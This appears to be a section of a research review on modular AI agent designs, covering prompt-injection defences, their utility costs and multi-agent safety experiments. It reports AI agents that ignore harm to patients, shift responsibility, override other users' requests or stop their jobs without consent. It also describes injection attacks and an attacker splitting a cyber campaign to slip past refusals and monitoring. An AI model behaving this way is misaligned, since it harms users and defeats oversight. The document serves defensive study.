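*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that is more flexible than CaMeL. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted data in variables, but the planner can open one. After that, the planner's whole context counts as untrusted, and the system blocks most consequential actions.

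Costa and colleagues ran both FIDES and an ordinary single agent with and without enforcing the rules, so their results can separate two causes of lost utility. The table shows GPT-4o's results without attacks, in percent. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
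| Single agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES scores 34.3 points below the unrestricted agent when it enforces its rules. Most of that loss, 23.7 points, occurs even without enforcement. GPT-4o confused the names of variables and often didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the loss without enforcement fell to 6.3 points. This part of the loss seems to shrink as models improve, like the losses in the puzzles that divided information between agents.

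The rules themselves reduce performance by another 10.6 points. A better model can recover some of this loss by finding plans that comply with the rules, but in many of the failed tasks the system worked as intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

The single agent loses far more under the same rules, 42.4 points on average, because reading one email makes its whole context untrusted. If a developer enforces such rules anyway, splitting the agent improves performance by about 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Splitting lowers performance only when compared with an agent that has no rules. No injections succeeded against either system with the rules in place, compared with 152 against the single agent and 21 against FIDES without them.

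### Stricter flow rules

In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, a planner writes a complete plan once, as in CaMeL, and SPA checks the plan before any tool runs. If any call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated attempts could give an attacker a way to influence it.

Each value has a level of confidentiality, *C*, and a level of integrity, *I*, which measures how far the system trusts it. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

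*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*)

The first condition keeps secrets from reaching places not cleared for them. The second keeps untrusted data out of actions that need trusted input. A value derived from several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. If the email tool required trusted input, SPA would reject the plan to send the hotel's address, even to the sister.

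With GPT-5.4-nano, these rules cut utility from 53.0% to 29.0%, a relative loss of 45%. The flow check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan used one tool's untrusted output as input to another.

The flow rules added almost no measured protection, reducing successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. Few attacks succeeded even without the rules because the plan was already fixed when the agent read the injected text. But AgentDojo's injections mostly try to make an agent take a new action, so the results probably understate the value of rules that would stop a payment to the wrong account on an otherwise genuine invoice.

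Girrens and Wang also measured the effect of hiding other kinds of information. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, one planner could read the stored results of earlier requests, while another could read only descriptions of them. The restriction lowered overall utility by 3.4 points, from 65.9% to 62.5%. On banking and travel, the difference was at least 20 points, but a different planner did better in each.

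Hiding the real tools from the planner reduced utility much more. In that mode, the planner works with imagined tools based on the user's request, and the system later matches them to real ones. Utility fell to 14.1% even without the flow rules, because the matching failed in about three quarters of runs.

### Restricting actions instead of information

A developer can also restrict an agent's authority without limiting the information it receives. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a checkpoint outside the model that tracks everything an agent has done in a session. The checkpoint can allow an agent to read confidential files or to email outsiders, but not both. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets no more authority than the first.

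Muruaga tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 949 AgentDojo cases that contain injections. In strict mode, the system refused any action that needed approval. In interactive mode, a simulated user approved those actions. The table shows the share of user tasks completed.

| Setting | No checkpoint | Strict | With user approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
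| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| All 949 cases | 84.1% | 70.2% | 75.5% |

The overall loss is 13.9 points in strict mode and 8.6 with approval. (The percentages in the last row are weighted averages of the rows above.)

To test security without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The checkpoint stopped every attempt to send data out. Of all 609 attacks, 18 succeeded, mostly because the harmful action was of the same type as something the user had asked for, such as creating a calendar event.

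This approach also adds development work, since someone has to write the list of forbidden combinations for each setting. The AgentDojo settings needed only three to seven forbidden pairs each, but on another benchmark, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

### When untrusted data has to decide the next step

Most of the loss that better models can't remove occurs because some legitimate tasks depend on untrusted data. Sometimes the data only fills in the details of an action, like the hotel's address in the message to the sister. CaMeL can allow this if the tool's rules permit it, while SPA often rejects it. In harder cases, the data determines which action to take.

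In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. No fixed list of tool calls works for every inbox. They call such tasks *data dependent*, and classified every AgentDojo task in this way.

| Type of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no need to interpret untrusted text | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
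| Fixed steps, but a quarantined model must interpret text | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

When Costa and colleagues enforced the rules, the single agent lost the most performance in Banking and Slack, which have the most data-dependent tasks.

A planner can handle some of these tasks with very little information from untrusted data. In the meeting example, the quarantined model could return only "yes" or "no" to the planner and store the meeting details in a variable the planner never reads. The untrusted emails can then influence the planner's decision by at most one bit. If the quarantined model instead chooses among *k* possible actions, the limit is log₂ *k* bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten actions. An attacker could still cause the wrong choice, but couldn't add an action that isn't on the list.

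Limiting answers to a set of options works only if the designer or planner can list those options in advance. They can't do that for a request to do whatever the conference organiser asks. Costa and colleagues left these limited answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

Hiding data can also lead an agent to succeed for the wrong reason. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines of the transactions but not the amounts. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which passed the benchmark's check but might not have satisfied a real user.

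### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem even less suited to this kind of separation, because each click normally depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a program with branches for many possible situations. For example, the program uses a quarantined vision model to check whether a cookie banner is visible, and closes the banner if so.

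These programs are far longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches compared with 5 and 4. About half of each program consists of alternatives that a given run never uses, but the branches were essential. On one set of 60 tasks, with up to three attempts each, the full version solved 58%, compared with 18% for a version without the new planning method.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure allows five attempts per task. On the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the restricted version solved 56.9% in at least one of five attempts but only 28.4% on the first. To benefit from the extra attempts, someone would have to recognise which ones had worked. The single-attempt figure somewhat understates how much performance the design retains, because the undefended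 agent would probably not solve all 109 tasks again either.

The reported 19% improvement for a small open model has a similar problem. The restricted system scored 29.0% with three attempts, while the small model alone scored 24.4%, apparently with one attempt. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successful by default. With one attempt, and with those tasks still included, the restricted system would score 22.0%, slightly less than the small model alone. The restricted system also used a much stronger model as its planner.

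CaMeL's version planned once and used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step. The two solved similar shares of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, 41.7% for CaMeL's version and 33.3% for the FIDES-based one.

The protection is also weaker than in AgentDojo. An attacker can't add actions to the program but can mislead the vision model into choosing the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks against this, but their attacks got past both.

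### AgentDyn, where plans have to change

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well defences that plan in advance perform. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues use different criteria, so their count of what they call data-dependent tasks is higher, at roughly 20.

A system's score can depend heavily on the share of tasks that require replanning. Suppose a system solves 80% of the tasks it can plan in advance and none of the others. It scores 75% if 6% of tasks require replanning, but 40% if half of them do.

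All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning, and each contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo tasks. The table shows utility without attacks for four defences that restrict an agent's tools or actions. Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start, Progent updates permissions during the task, and DRIFT plans in advance but can approve some departures from the plan.

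| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attacks that succeed (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's score of zero follows largely from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, so it is a worst case rather than an estimate for ordinary work. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out the usual way to get past a blocked action. Still, tasks like logging in when a website asks are common, and even DRIFT, the most flexible of the four defences, lost 15 to 27 points. Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attacks, but they report that the defences also did badly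 with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Defences that filter text can also lose useful content. PromptGuard2, which scans tool outputs for injections, didn't reduce GPT-4o's utility when there were no attacks. Under attack, utility was 20.8%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because the filter discards the entire output when it finds an injection. If the discarded output includes an email with a verification code the agent needs, the agent can't continue.

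### A boundary that moves during the task

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by deciding piece by piece what the agent may rely on. At the start, the system trusts only the user's request. A small trained model then divides each tool's output into segments and keeps only those the task needs, leaving out both harmful and irrelevant ones. It uses the segments it has kept to judge later ones. For example, an email with a verification code becomes relevant once the agent has reached a login page.

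With GPT-4o, this raised utility without attacks from 53.3% to 63.3% on AgentDyn and from 70.9% to 79.1% on AgentDojo, so the performance tax was negative. The attack success rate on AgentDyn fell from 37.8% to 4.4%, and token use rose by only 9% to 16%. Removing irrelevant text may have made the tasks easier, as in the experiments on long contexts. But the gain on AgentDyn was six tasks out of 60, and with GPT-4o-mini utility fell slightly on both benchmarks.

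In return, the developer gives up CaMeL's guarantee that the interpreter will block a forbidden action however persuasive the injected text is, because ATrust relies on a model to judge relevance. When Zhang and Lu designed attacks specifically against ATrust, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6% to as much as 12.1%. That is still far below the 50.2% for the undefended agent, but it may be too high for an agent with access to a payment card.

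### Counting human approvals as a cost

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to restricted systems. They put the reported loss for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo. But those figures compare a restricted agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that can take any action without approval. Many products ask the user to approve consequential actions, and the usual utility score doesn't count those interruptions.

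They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

The ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action, while an agent that tracks where its data came from needs approval only when an action would break a rule. The table shows results with o3-mini on AgentDojo. Prudentia is Kolluri and colleagues' own system, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the rules and is designed to avoid breaking them.

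| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with data tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

The restricted designs do much better on this measure. The ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can confirm once that the email is genuine, and the agent can then do all ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 versus 37) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

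Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, where it needed no approvals, blocked every attack and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models. WASP's design affects this result as much as AgentDyn's affects CaMeL's, but in Prudentia's favour. The user tasks in WASP are to upvote a post or add a comment, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

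The argument applies only if the competing product also asks for approval. If a rival lets its agent act without approval, the developer is still comparing 50.1% with the rival's full score, and the rival's users bear the risk. The data-tracking rules also replace approvals only as a defence against attacks, so a user may still want to confirm a payment in case the model misunderstood the request.

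Approvals may also protect less than they appear to, since people who see many requests start to accept them without reading. *Bounded Agents* and Prudentia both assume that the user always approves legitimate actions, and Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user stops every attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on approval requests, hypothesising that too many requests tire reviewers and that an attacker could deliberately flood them. It also hypothesises that strict enforcement reduces utility mainly because the written policies are incomplete, so better policies would recover part of the loss.

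### Why the losses can't be ranked

The studies used different models and baselines, so CaMeL's loss of 7 points and SPA's loss of 24 don't show that CaMeL reduces performance less than SPA. Results can vary widely even for the same design. When Zhang and Lu ran CaMeL on AgentDojo themselves, it scored between 32% and 52% depending on the model.

| Result on AgentDojo | Model | Compared with | Loss in points |
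|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Agent without restrictions | 34.3 |
| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano | Same planner without flow rules | 24.0 |
| *Bounded Agents*, strict | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent without restrictions, under attack | 13.9 |
| CaMeL, run by Zhang and Lu | Qwen3-Coder | Agent without restrictions | 21.0 |
| CaMeL, run by Zhang and Lu | Kimi-K2.5 | Agent without restrictions | 46.6 |

Kimi-K2.5 had the highest undefended score of the five models Zhang and Lu tested, at 90.1%, but lost the most with CaMeL, so a weak model can't fully explain CaMeL's larger losses. The prompts, the code version or the treatment of blocked actions may also matter.

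SPA's 24-point loss reflects only the effect of its flow rules, because its baseline already had a planner that couldn't react to what the tools returned. The loss relative to an unrestricted agent could be larger.

Scores differ between papers even when no defence is used. Costa and colleagues measured 84.3% for GPT-4o, while Zhang and Lu measured 70.9% for a model of the same name on the same benchmark, both averaged over the four settings. That 13-point difference is about as large as the entire loss reported in *Bounded Agents*.

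A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and the same surrounding program. Their own system stores sensitive data outside the agent and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary made by fixed rules. A separate component carries out an action only if it exactly matches the request the policy approved.

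| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| IPIGuard | 65.0% | 52.0% | 15.3% |
| DRIFT | 59.8% | 52.8% | 2.4% |
| Faramesh | 60.8% | 47.7% | 22.9% |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |

Here the defences lower the utility score by 5 to 10 points in ordinary use. SecureClaw scores 9.3 points lower than the undefended agent when there are no attacks and 9.4 points higher when there are, so it would complete more tasks overall only if roughly half or more of them contained an attack. Few users face attacks nearly that often, so most developers would have to justify such a system by the damage a successful attack would do, which the utility score doesn't measure.

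## Experiments on whether splitting makes a system safer

A loss of performance counts as a safety tax only if splitting the system makes it safer. Advocates of modular systems claim three benefits: limited permissions, steps that people can inspect, and independent checks by other components. The evidence is strongest for limited permissions, since the security benchmarks show that rules enforced outside the model stop nearly all of the standard prompt injections. The evidence for the other two is mixed, and in some experiments a team of agents behaved less safely than a single agent using the same model.

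### Factored cognition

The case for inspectable steps is older than today's agents. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In a 2018 talk, Ought described how people could do this. Each person receives one question in an isolated workspace and can answer it, take notes or send sub-questions to other people, who work in the same way. Each person spends at most about 15 minutes on a workspace, so they don't build up an understanding of the problem that isn't recorded.

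An AI would then learn to imitate these recorded steps. Any bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought considered this a much better starting point, though far from a guarantee of good behaviour.

Ought also expected some problems to be hard to split up this way. Someone who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts by solving many easier ones. Much of what they have learned is hard to write down, so a severe loss occurs when the exercise is handed to a stranger who has only 15 minutes.

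Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a language model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the isolated version, one context received only the question of when The Shins formed, and another received only the same question about Paramore. The model then answered the original question from the two dates.

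The researchers tested whether the model's stated reasoning was *faithful*, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer. They couldn't observe this directly, so the tests were indirect. In one, they planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any fall in accuracy showed an influence that the reasoning left out.

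| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The isolated version got 18.2% of answers wrong, compared with 14.0% for ordinary reasoning. Some of the extra errors came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

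The middle column helps to show what isolation contributed. Writing subquestions in a single context made the model rely much more on its stated steps, with almost no loss of accuracy. Separate contexts increased this reliance only slightly, but they greatly reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, because a context that contains only a subquestion doesn't contain the user's opinion. Keeping injected text away from a planner works the same way.

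These results come from one old model and do not seem to have been directly replicated on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still lists answering subproblems separately as a way to improve faithfulness. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only one kind of hint, but if the result holds more widely, isolating subproblems may improve faithfulness less today than it did in 2023.

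Inspecting steps one at a time can also miss harm that is visible only in the whole, so someone still has to check how the steps fit together. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes attackers who got past both a model's refusals and its developer's monitoring by splitting a cyber campaign into subtasks that looked harmless.

### Teams that behave less safely than one agent

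The same narrowing can affect the agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on ten consulting jobs and two programming jobs. Each consulting job resembled a case in which a US regulator had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans.

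Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than a single agent but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters also scored the teams' consulting proposals lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Some agents raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

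The size of the gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 also scored low on ethics when it worked alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. They tested five Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. In the basic team, a manager divided a programming job among eight coders, who could not message one another.

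In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

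With Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from the model's capability or its results on a different task.

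The researchers then changed the team in several ways. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the basic team's safety score, pooled over the five models.

| Design | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

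The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Together, the lead and the specification more than closed the gap on sepsis and closed about two thirds of the gap on the recommender, where the lead alone had no clear effect.

The group chat didn't reliably help. With Mythos Preview, it closed most of the gap on sepsis, but with Opus 4.6 it closed none of it. Reviews by separate agents, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety.

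Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. They used a model to check the logs for whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis job, teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed harm sometimes ignored it, explained it away, or said another agent should deal with it.

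Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduces the sepsis gap from 24.1 points to 3.9, so these behaviours account for 84% of it. On the recommender, they account for only 16%, which could be chance. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% doesn't prove that making agents test and fix more would close the gap.

The safety score doesn't account for cost, so a higher score isn't always better. A program that treats every patient would score 100%. The experiment shows that teams trade safety against cost differently from single agents, with the single agent's choice as the standard.

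None of these teams had the restrictions that a safety-minded design would include. Every agent could run commands in the same workspace, and every coder could edit files there. The results therefore show that dividing the work doesn't by itself make a system safer, but not how well components with such restrictions would perform.

The most successful fix also conflicts with restricting components. The safety lead could see the whole system and change any file, and modular designs try to avoid giving one agent both abilities. A lead that can inspect everything but only block a release might keep most of the benefit. In the closest variant tested, coders reported concerns to the manager, who could read files but not edit them, and this didn't reliably close the gap.

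### A separate agent for each user

Some systems give each person a separate agent. For example, three colleagues booking a trip together may each have an assistant with access to their private calendar and inbox. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everybody, using 77 scenarios in which users compete for a limited resource. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could communicate.

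| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

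In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A shared agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The clinic results resemble diffusion of responsibility. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. When the Opus 5 team missed one of these patients, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the patient had them in 57%, so better communication alone would not have prevented many of these failures. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

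Some agents also harmed other users directly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the personal-assistant setting, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

As in *Aligning AI Teams*, the best fix depended on the task. In the computing-budget task, adding a lead that ranked jobs by value raised teams of four and eight above the shared agent. In the clinic task, adding three instructions, including one against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%. The shared agent scored 84.3%, but apparently without those instructions.

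For the personal assistants, ordinary software worked better than a lead. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of runs it finished before the message reached its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a program that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the Opus 5 failures, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged and 47% for letting only a lead check out.

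The experiment tests a harder problem than splitting one user's task, because its users want different things. It mostly measures how well the agents serve the group, rather than safety in a narrow sense. But a developer who gives each user a separate agent to protect privacy would face the same losses, and giving one agent everyone's requests would remove that protection.

### How independent the checks are

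Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a reviewer with a fresh context does better, using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a reviewer finds (*R*) with the share of its reports that are correct (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session. This difference is too small to show a benefit from the fresh context. Reviewing the work twice in the original session scored 21.7%.

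*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song, in which a second round of review by the same model lowered performance and increased false positives by 62%. Song attributed this to the model amplifying its existing false confidence instead of gaining a new perspective. A second reviewer that uses a different model might do better, and a developer could add one to a single agent too.

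Even different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. If that continues, replacing the reviewer with a model from another company will add less independence than it does now.

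A reviewer with different information may also fail to persuade the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups using the other models in only 17% to 36%.

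Letting a reviewer block the work instead of voting on it would avoid that problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, reviewers could reject any coder's part of the program, but their teams still didn't reliably match a single agent on safety.

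## Deployed systems: what developers build and what they pay

Companies that sell agents choose a design and pay to run it, so their products show which costs they accept. Most of their figures come from internal tests that nobody else can repeat, which makes them weaker evidence than the experiments. But companies know things that no benchmark measures, such as how long customers will wait for an answer.

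### Two accounts from June 2025

The practical debate began with two posts published a day apart. "Don't Build Multi-Agents", by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued for single agents. Cognition makes the programming assistant Devin. According to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's first principle was that agents should share the full record of their work. A subagent that receives only a short message has no record of earlier decisions and may misinterpret its task.

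In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan described two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds the background and the other makes the bird, but the two parts belong to different games. Sharing the full record beforehand only partly helps, because agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another. On long tasks the record becomes too long for the context, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

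Anthropic made the opposite choice for its web research product. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and combines their findings. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. These results convinced Willison (2025), who had doubted that running several agents was worth the trouble.

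Anthropic's single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. If the 90.2% is a relative gain in correct answers, the multi-agent system used about twice as many tokens per correct answer as the single agent. This estimate is rough because the token figures are averages over general use. The difference in money may be smaller, since Sonnet 4 costs less per token than Opus 4.

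Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work. However, a single agent with a 200,000-token context would have needed compaction or something similar to use as many tokens as the team.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* interprets the two posts as addressing the same problem of how to give each agent the context it needs. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks, since subagents that edit the same program can interfere with each other in a way that subagents reading different web pages can't. Yan pointed out that Claude Code and a similar product, OpenCode, used subagents only for reading.

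### What the two companies advise now

Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its January 2026 guidance says that a multi-agent system uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task (Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). The extra tokens go on duplicated context, coordination messages and summaries for handoffs. Anthropic also describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a single agent with a better prompt did equally well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*).

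In April 2026, Anthropic recommended that most developers who need several agents start with an orchestrator and subagents that do short, well-defined jobs. It warned that important details are often lost after several handoffs through the orchestrator. It also warned that a verifier without explicit criteria will approve whatever it receives, which gives only the appearance of quality control.

Cognition moved in the other direction, towards multi-agent systems. In April 2026, Yan wrote that a narrower class of these systems now works. Cognition's summary of his post says that in this class "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can read, criticise and advise, but only one makes the edits.

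ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Devin uses one agent to write a change to a program and a second to review it without seeing the first one's context. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The first agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reports to act on, because the reviewer can't always tell a bug from something the user asked for.

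Cognition credits much of this result to the reviewer's short, clean context. But the figures don't include false alarms or a comparison with a reviewer that had the full context. Song's experiment also found no clear benefit from a fresh context. Cognition's experience is therefore good evidence for having a second agent review the work, but weak evidence that the separate context makes the review effective.

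Cognition also tried to save money by having a small, fast model do the work and call a stronger one when it got stuck. Its own model, SWE-1.5, wasn't good enough at determining when to call the stronger model or what to put in the query. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, such as Claude and GPT, each handling the subtasks it was best at, but using two expensive models removes most of the saving.

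For jobs that take up to a week, a manager agent divides the work among several copies of Devin, each on its own virtual machine, instead of having one agent make all the edits. Cognition still has trouble getting one copy to report a discovery that should change what the others do.

Cognition lets only one agent make edits. This restricts the other agents' permissions, though Cognition adopted the rule to avoid conflicting changes. A safety researcher would also want to limit the information agents receive, but Cognition advises developers to share as much context as possible with every agent except the reviewer. The editing agent still has the user's instructions, the full history and the most powerful tools, so it keeps most of the authority.

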